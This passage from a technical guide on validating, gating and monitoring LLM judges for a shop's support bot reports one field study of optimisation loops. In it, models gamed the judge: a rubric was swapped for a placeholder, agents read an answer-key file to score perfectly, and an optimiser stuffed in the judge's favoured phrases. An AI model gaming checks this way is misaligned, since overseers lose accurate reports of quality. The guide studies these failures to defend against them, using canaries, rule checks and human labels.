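But a team can reverse a bad change only if it notices it, and the pass rate alone won't reveal one, because it falls both when the judge becomes too strict and when the answers get worse. The harm may also remain after the team reverses the change. The shop can restore the old prompt but can't recall the false deadlines that customers have already received. Small additions to a prompt can also have large effects. In Commey's tests, the generic rules that ruined one model's document-based answers also raised its data-extraction score from 4 to 22 out of 30. Those tests were small and didn't involve judges,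 but an effect this large is visible even in 30 cases.

Testing a fix can also be quick and inexpensive. Four sets of verdicts on 470 answers take 1,880 evaluations, which would cost about $28 at the 1.5 cents per evaluation that Claude's merged prompt cost in Soumik's study. If only the changed verdicts need labels, two people can probably label them in an afternoon.

### Removing information and changing the method

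The objection is strongest when the fix only deletes something irrelevant, such as the bot's version name. A regression check, which confirms that the change hasn't broken anything, is then enough:

- Compare the old and new prompts on a few answers, and confirm that the question, the answer, the delivery date and the policy are still there.
- Judge 50 to 200 labelled answers with both prompts. This is the range that Commey suggests for a set small enough to run on every change.
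- Check that the code can still read every reply.
- Read each verdict that changed and look for a new error with a common cause.

If the fix makes none of 100 previously correct verdicts wrong, the true rate of new errors is probably below 3%. The team should also recheck its pass mark. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, leftover metadata lowered Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate by 22 points, so removing it could raise acceptance by a similar amount. A pass mark tuned to the distorted scores would then be too low.

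Most other lightweight fixes change how the judge reaches its verdict. These include an order swap with a tie rule, a rubric, chain of thought, self-criticism, and instructions to ignore formatting or metadata that stays in the prompt. Any of these could change correct verdicts, so they need the full test. Deleting a field that might contain evidence, such as a reviewer's comments, also needs the full test.

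### Adopt, trial or reject

If the team lacks the evidence to adopt or reject a fix, it can run a trial. The judge evaluates each answer with both the old and the new prompt, the pipeline keeps using the old prompt's verdict, and staff label the answers on which the two verdicts disagree. This collects the missing evidence from real traffic without letting the untested prompt affect results. The trial should have an end date and a target number of labels, or it may go on indefinitely.

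The checklist applies to fixes that change how the judge reaches its verdict. The team should adopt such a fix only if every row supports adoption, and reject it if any row supports rejection.

| Evidence | Adopt | Trial | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion, from all four sets of verdicts | The shift is clearly smaller, and the interval for the effect excludes zero | The shift looks smaller, but the interval includes zero | The shift is no smaller in a test large enough to detect a useful reduction, or it has overshot and become larger in the other direction |
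| Accuracy against human labels | The whole interval lies above the limit for acceptable loss | The interval includes the limit | The whole interval lies below the limit |
| High-harm cases | Enough cases for a separate result, with no sign of a net loss | Too few cases to tell | Clearly more verdicts spoiled than repaired |
| Easy and close cases | Separate results, with no unacceptable loss in either | Only an overall result | An unacceptable loss in a group that the pipeline often handles |
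| Match with production | Same judge version, task and language | Good results from a similar judge or task | A clear failure on the judge, task or language in use |
| Planning | Limit, groups and number of comparisons fixed in advance, and wording chosen on other data | Wording chosen on the test data | – |
| Cost | Acceptable extra calls, tokens and delay | Not yet measured under real traffic | Too slow or expensive for the pipeline |

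## Matching the safeguards to the use, and monitoring them

A fix that passes the adoption checklist may be excessive for one use of the judge and insufficient for another. If the shop's judge ranks two draft prompts wrongly, the team can repeat the comparison next week, but it can't take back an answer the judge passed that tells a customer a swollen battery is safe to charge. The team should therefore start from the error that would do the most harm and look for the cheapest safeguards that protect against it.

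| Use | Costliest error | Can the team undo it? | Least that will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | A bias towards one system reverses the order | Usually, by judging the stored answers again | Hide the systems' names, judge pairs in both orders, use a judge from an unrelated model family and report intervals. If the lead is small, label answers from every system |
| Gating releases | A version below the bar goes out | Partly. The old version can come back, but customers may already have acted on wrong answers | The same blinding, human labels for the new version, and a corrected pass rate whose whole interval clears the bar |
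| Filtering single outputs for safety | A harmful output gets through | No, once someone has acted on it | An audit with known harmful outputs, rules for anything code can check, and a person for doubtful cases |
| Steering a system that is optimised against the judge | The system gets better at pleasing the judge and not at the task | Only if the team notices and has kept earlier versions | Rules that the judge can't overrule, hidden test cases with human labels, and a new audit whenever the outputs change character |

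### Why a good ranker can be a bad gate

A judge can be good enough to rank answers but useless for deciding which ones pass. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. When two answers to the same task had different ratings, every set-up picked the higher-rated one more often than chance, though the

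 best set-up with near-complete results did so only 65.8% of the time (counting ties as half right). The workers gave 61.1% of the 4,501 test answers at least a 7 on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits. The set-ups' pass rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

Claude Opus 4.7 and one fine-tuned judge ordered the answers about equally well (59.5% and 59.6%), but Claude passed 3% of them and the other judge passed about 90%. Matching the workers' average score doesn't fix the pass rate either. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points too high, yet it passed 78.4% of answers because its scores were bunched near the pass mark. Each answer had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement about order is noise. But random noise can't explain why Claude's scores averaged 3.2 points below the workers'.

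A team that needs a gate should therefore choose its judge by how accurately it estimates the pass rate. When Lyu and Thompson chose the set-up with the best ordering on half of the tasks, its pass rate on the other half was off by 10.5 points on average. Choosing the set-up with the most accurate pass rate reduced the error to 5.8 points. Calibrating the judges with human labels almost eliminated the error in the overall pass rate, but so did ignoring the judge and using the pass rate of the labelled answers as a constant estimate. That estimate would stay the same for next month's bot, however bad it was.

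### Lopsided errors in a safety filter

In a filter, holding back a good answer does much less harm than letting a bad one through, because staff can release the good answer later. The shop should therefore hold an answer if either the judge or a rule flags it, and treat an unreadable reply from the judge as a flag.

The audit also needs many known harmful examples. If the judge catches all 30 examples in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. Catching all 300 in a larger test would lower that limit to about 1%, but only for the kinds of harm tested. If the bot produces 500 harmful answers a month, a judge with a 1% miss rate would miss about five of them.

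### What a wrong decision costs

Extra judge calls cost much less than expert labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $0.001 a call in Soumik's tests, so doubling 100,000 monthly calls at that rate would add $100 a month. A clinician's rating cost $9.17 in the Rwandan study, so 470 labels at that price would have a one-time cost of about $4,300, equal to 43 months of the extra calls.

Which safeguard is worth buying depends on the cost of a wrong verdict. Suppose either safeguard would prevent 100 wrong verdicts a month, or one in every thousand. The labels stay useful for a year, so their cost averages about $360 a month. The cost of each error is hypothetical.

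| Wrong verdict | Cost of each | Saved by preventing 100 a month | Worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draft goes into the wrong review queue | $0.10 | $10 | Neither |
| The gate blocks a good answer, and the customer contacts staff | $2 | $200 | Extra calls |
| The gate passes a false deadline, and the shop honours it | $80 | $8,000 | Both |

The table assumes that the extra calls work, which the team can't know without some labels. In the middle row, the team could label only the verdicts that a fix changed. In the earlier 470-answer example, that meant labeling about 70 answers for roughly $640, which the savings would cover in a few months. In the bottom row, the team should collect labels before adopting a fix.

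For a release gate, the calculation is per release. If shipping the worse bot costs $20,000 and an audit cuts the chance of doing so from 20% to 10%, the audit saves an average of $2,000 per release and pays for itself by the third. If the bot is an internal tool and a bad release costs $500, the audit takes 87 releases to pay for itself. Serious harm to a customer can't sensibly be priced per error, so for a safety filter the team should set a maximum miss rate and pay for whatever evidence is needed to show that the filter stays within it.

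### What happens when a system is optimised against the judge

Some teams let one model keep rewriting a system's prompt and adopt whichever version the judge scores highest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field study from September, describes several months of running such loops on contract review, compliance checks and code assessment.

An early prototype of the loop was meant to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings, but the optimising model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no ratings, and the parser recorded each missing rating as a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the average human rating than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop adopted the broken prompt.

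Wahi sorts the failures into four classes. The paper gives the total as eleven, but its catalogue lists twelve.

| Class | Failures |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | Leniency towards tidy code with serious faults; a stray semicolon ranked above an illegal contract term; correct reasoning failed for its wording; a score given first and justified afterwards |
| Scoring code and metrics | Default scores for broken replies; correct answers that crashed the scorer because their format had changed; a word-overlap threshold that failed correct but shortened quotations |
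| Wrong labels | An import error that reversed some human decisions; a test case that no honest answer could pass |
| Reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) | Reading the answer key; copying the judge's favourite phrases; tuning a judge until it fitted only its tuning examples |

Several of these problems did far more damage inside a loop than they would have in a single evaluation. The import error labelled some contracts compliant although they lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the loop counted this as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In another run, the optimising model began every explanation with a stock paragraph full of the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faults.

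### Why a static test misses these errors

An audit measures the judge on ordinary outputs, but an optimiser selects unusual ones. Let a candidate's score be s = q + e, where q is its quality and e is the judge's error, all measured from their averages. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected error of a candidate with score s is

E(e | s) = s × σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

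Suppose that the judge's errors account for a fifth of the variance in scores. If a candidate scores 5 points above average, then on average 1 point of that lead comes from error. For a candidate that scores 20 points above average, it is 4 points. The judge's errors average out to zero in a random sample, but the loop keeps only the top scorers, which tend to be overrated.

Rare weaknesses are a bigger problem because an audit can miss them and an optimization loop can still find them. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 contains a phrase that the judge always rewards. An audit of 470 answers has less than a 5% chance of including such a candidate. A loop that tries 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding one, and if it does, it will build every later version on that phrase.

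Test cases hidden from the optimising model are only a partial defence. On Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi takes this as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and an LLM judge graded both groups. A phrase that fools the judge on visible cases will also fool it on hidden ones. Hidden cases show whether the system has memorised the test, but the team needs human labels or another kind of check to tell whether the system has learned to exploit the judge.

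### The case for rule-based checks

Wahi's remedy takes the final decision away from the judge. Before a language model reviews a proposed change to a prompt, code checks that the prompt still works, that its required output format is the same, and that the change is small and doesn't tell the agent to read files or run commands. The model can't overrule a rejection by the code. If the change passes both the code checks and the model's review, the loop tries it and reverses it if the pass rate drops.

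The code checks use almost no tokens compared with running the tests. In the one run with full records, proposing and reviewing a change used about 15,000 tokens, while running the tests used about 45 million.

The system logged 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds, but the rules achieved less than that count suggests. In six cases, the pass rate fell after the reviewer had approved a change, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. These cases are good evidence that a language model's approval isn't enough, but the rerun caught them, and on the contract suites the rerun also depends on an LLM judge. Two more were rejections of an optimising model that had followed its own instructions, which allowed more examples than the rule did. Another was the placeholder prompt, which the loop had adopted and only a human audit caught, according to an earlier passage. That leaves three blocked instructions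 to use forbidden tools and one failed integrity check.

The integrity check came about by accident, when some agents passed all 47 cases in a test suite even though one case wrongly required them to report a full stop as a fatal violation. They had found a file with the expected answers. Without file access, one of them scored 68.1%. Wahi now deliberately includes such impossible cases, called canaries, and investigates any perfect score. The shop could add a test question whose stored answer gives a false deadline of 97 days, and exclude it from the pass rate.

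For refund answers, code can compute the deadline from the delivery date and the type of item, then compare it with any date in the answer. It can also reject a prompt that is missing the policy clause. These rules won't catch a deadline phrased as "a fortnight on Friday" unless someone anticipated that wording, and they can't assess tone, so the judge is still useful for both.

Changing the judge's prompt was less effective. On 54 code repositories, four rounds of changes to the rubric and instructions did not increase the number of scores that exactly matched the reference ratings. Asking for reasons before the score then raised that number from 23 to 28, but the original prompt had already achieved 25, and 39 of the 54 reference ratings came from a model. RAND, a US research organisation, similarly found that automatic prompt optimisation often added noise or overfitted to synthetic test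 data, and that a single rubric graded more accurately than more complex pipelines.

Wahi's study shows that these failures happen in working systems, but not how common they are, because it has one author and covers one model family, mostly with single runs on suites of fewer than 20 cases. The easiest rules take so little effort that a team running such a loop has no good reason to omit them.

### Monitoring the judge after launch

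A judge that passed its audit in March may behave differently in June. The shop should call a dated model version instead of an alias such as "latest", and store that version with the prompt, settings, parser and pass mark under one version number. Even then, the provider can change how it runs the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) lists lower numerical precision and configuration changes among the causes of degraded results that are hard to detect from averages.

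To detect such changes, the shop can keep a set of 200 labelled answers and rerun the judge on them after every pipeline change, and once a week in case the provider has changed something. The alarm limit should allow for ordinary noise. If 3% of verdicts normally differ between two runs, the shop should expect six changes, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 2.4. An alarm set at 14 changes would go off by chance about three times in 1,000 runs. The limit should be stricter for dangerous answers, with a person checking as soon as the judge passes one that it used to catch.

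The standing set also helps explain changes in live results. If the live pass rate falls but the verdicts on its stored answers stay the same, the bot or the customers' questions have probably changed. If both change, the team should check the judge first. Commey recommends running the same automatic checks in production as in testing, so that a gap between the two sets of results reveals a problem.

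Staff also have to read a random sample of live answers, including ones the judge passed. If they read only flagged answers, they would never find the 200 unacceptable ones that the gate in the earlier example let through. If 1% of passed answers are unacceptable, a random sample of 100 of them a week has a 63% chance of including at least one unacceptable answer, and four weeks of samples have a 98% chance.

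Staff should add new kinds of mistake found in these samples to the standing set, and relabel the set when the refund policy changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes an open-source tool that can generate more tests by changing the formatting, wording or length of existing items. Its premise is that a judge's agreement with people on a small validation set gives limited assurance about how the judge will respond to such changes.

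Finally, the team needs a fallback for when an alarm goes off. The pipeline should return to the last version that passed its checks, or send answers to staff. The team should then re-judge everything judged since the last clean run. This may be enough to correct a ranking or a release decision, and for a filter it at least produces a list of customers to contact. Because providers retire old models, the team should also test a second judge before it needs one.

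### What official bodies and researchers recommend

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published its guidance in July 2026 for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers LLM judges directly:

- Evaluators should check the judge against human judgments on a representative sample.
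- They should consider whether a rule-based grader would do instead, depending on how complex the outputs are.
- They should apply the same criteria, rubric and grader to every model they compare.
- They may use several judges or rubrics, measure agreement between them, and apply prediction-powered inference.
- They should keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's, with the model version, provider, code version and settings.
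- They should refine prompts on one set of items and report results on another.

The guidance sets no minimum level of agreement between the judge and people, so a team can follow it and still use a poor judge. It also deals mainly with tests of what models can do and doesn't cover tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, so it omits much of what a team needs for a safety filter.

The guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of the draft, describes its practices as voluntary and says they cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks to argue that generalised linear mixed models, which can account for differences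 between questions, often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

Google's October procedure, like the Network's guidance, includes comparing LLM judges with people, and it adds repeated runs. Its main gap is that it doesn't include deliberate edits, which are also missing from the Network's guidance.

The most detailed list is in *LLJ Cards*, an academic paper by Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), which has 45 questions for teams to answer about a judge. Many cover topics that official guidance on testing treats more briefly, such as whose values the criteria reflect, what harm a wrong result could do, and when the team will recheck or retire the judge. The paper doesn't report any test of whether answering the questions leads to better judges. Some answers, such as a statement of researchers' own backgrounds, matter more when a judge assesses hate speech than when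 it checks refund dates.

### What a report of judged results should disclose

*DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for records of what AI agents have done, has a much shorter list. Anyone who adds an LLM judge to it must report the model family, the prompt version, the variation between repeated verdicts, the share of malformed replies, and how often the judge disagreed or abstained. These figures take little effort to collect, but they don't show whether the judge is right. A fuller report would contain:

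- the decision that depends on the result, and the rule for making it;
- the judge's exact version, provider, access date and settings;
- the full prompt and rubric, with a list of everything else the judge saw;
- the rules for ties, disagreements and unreadable replies, and how often each applied;
- the number of human labels, how the team chose the answers and the labellers, whether labellers saw the judge's verdict, and how well they agreed;
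- raw and corrected scores with intervals, and sensitivity and specificity for each system;
- separate results for high-harm cases;
- every prompt and fix the team tried, including those that failed, and the data it used to choose between them;
- whether anyone optimised the system against this judge, and which checks the judge could not overrule;
- known gaps in the tests, the date of the last check, and the events that will trigger the next one.

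A half-page record is enough for a choice between two draft prompts. If the shop tells customers that its bot is safe, it should also let an outside reviewer see the stored answers, labels and raw verdicts to recalculate the result.
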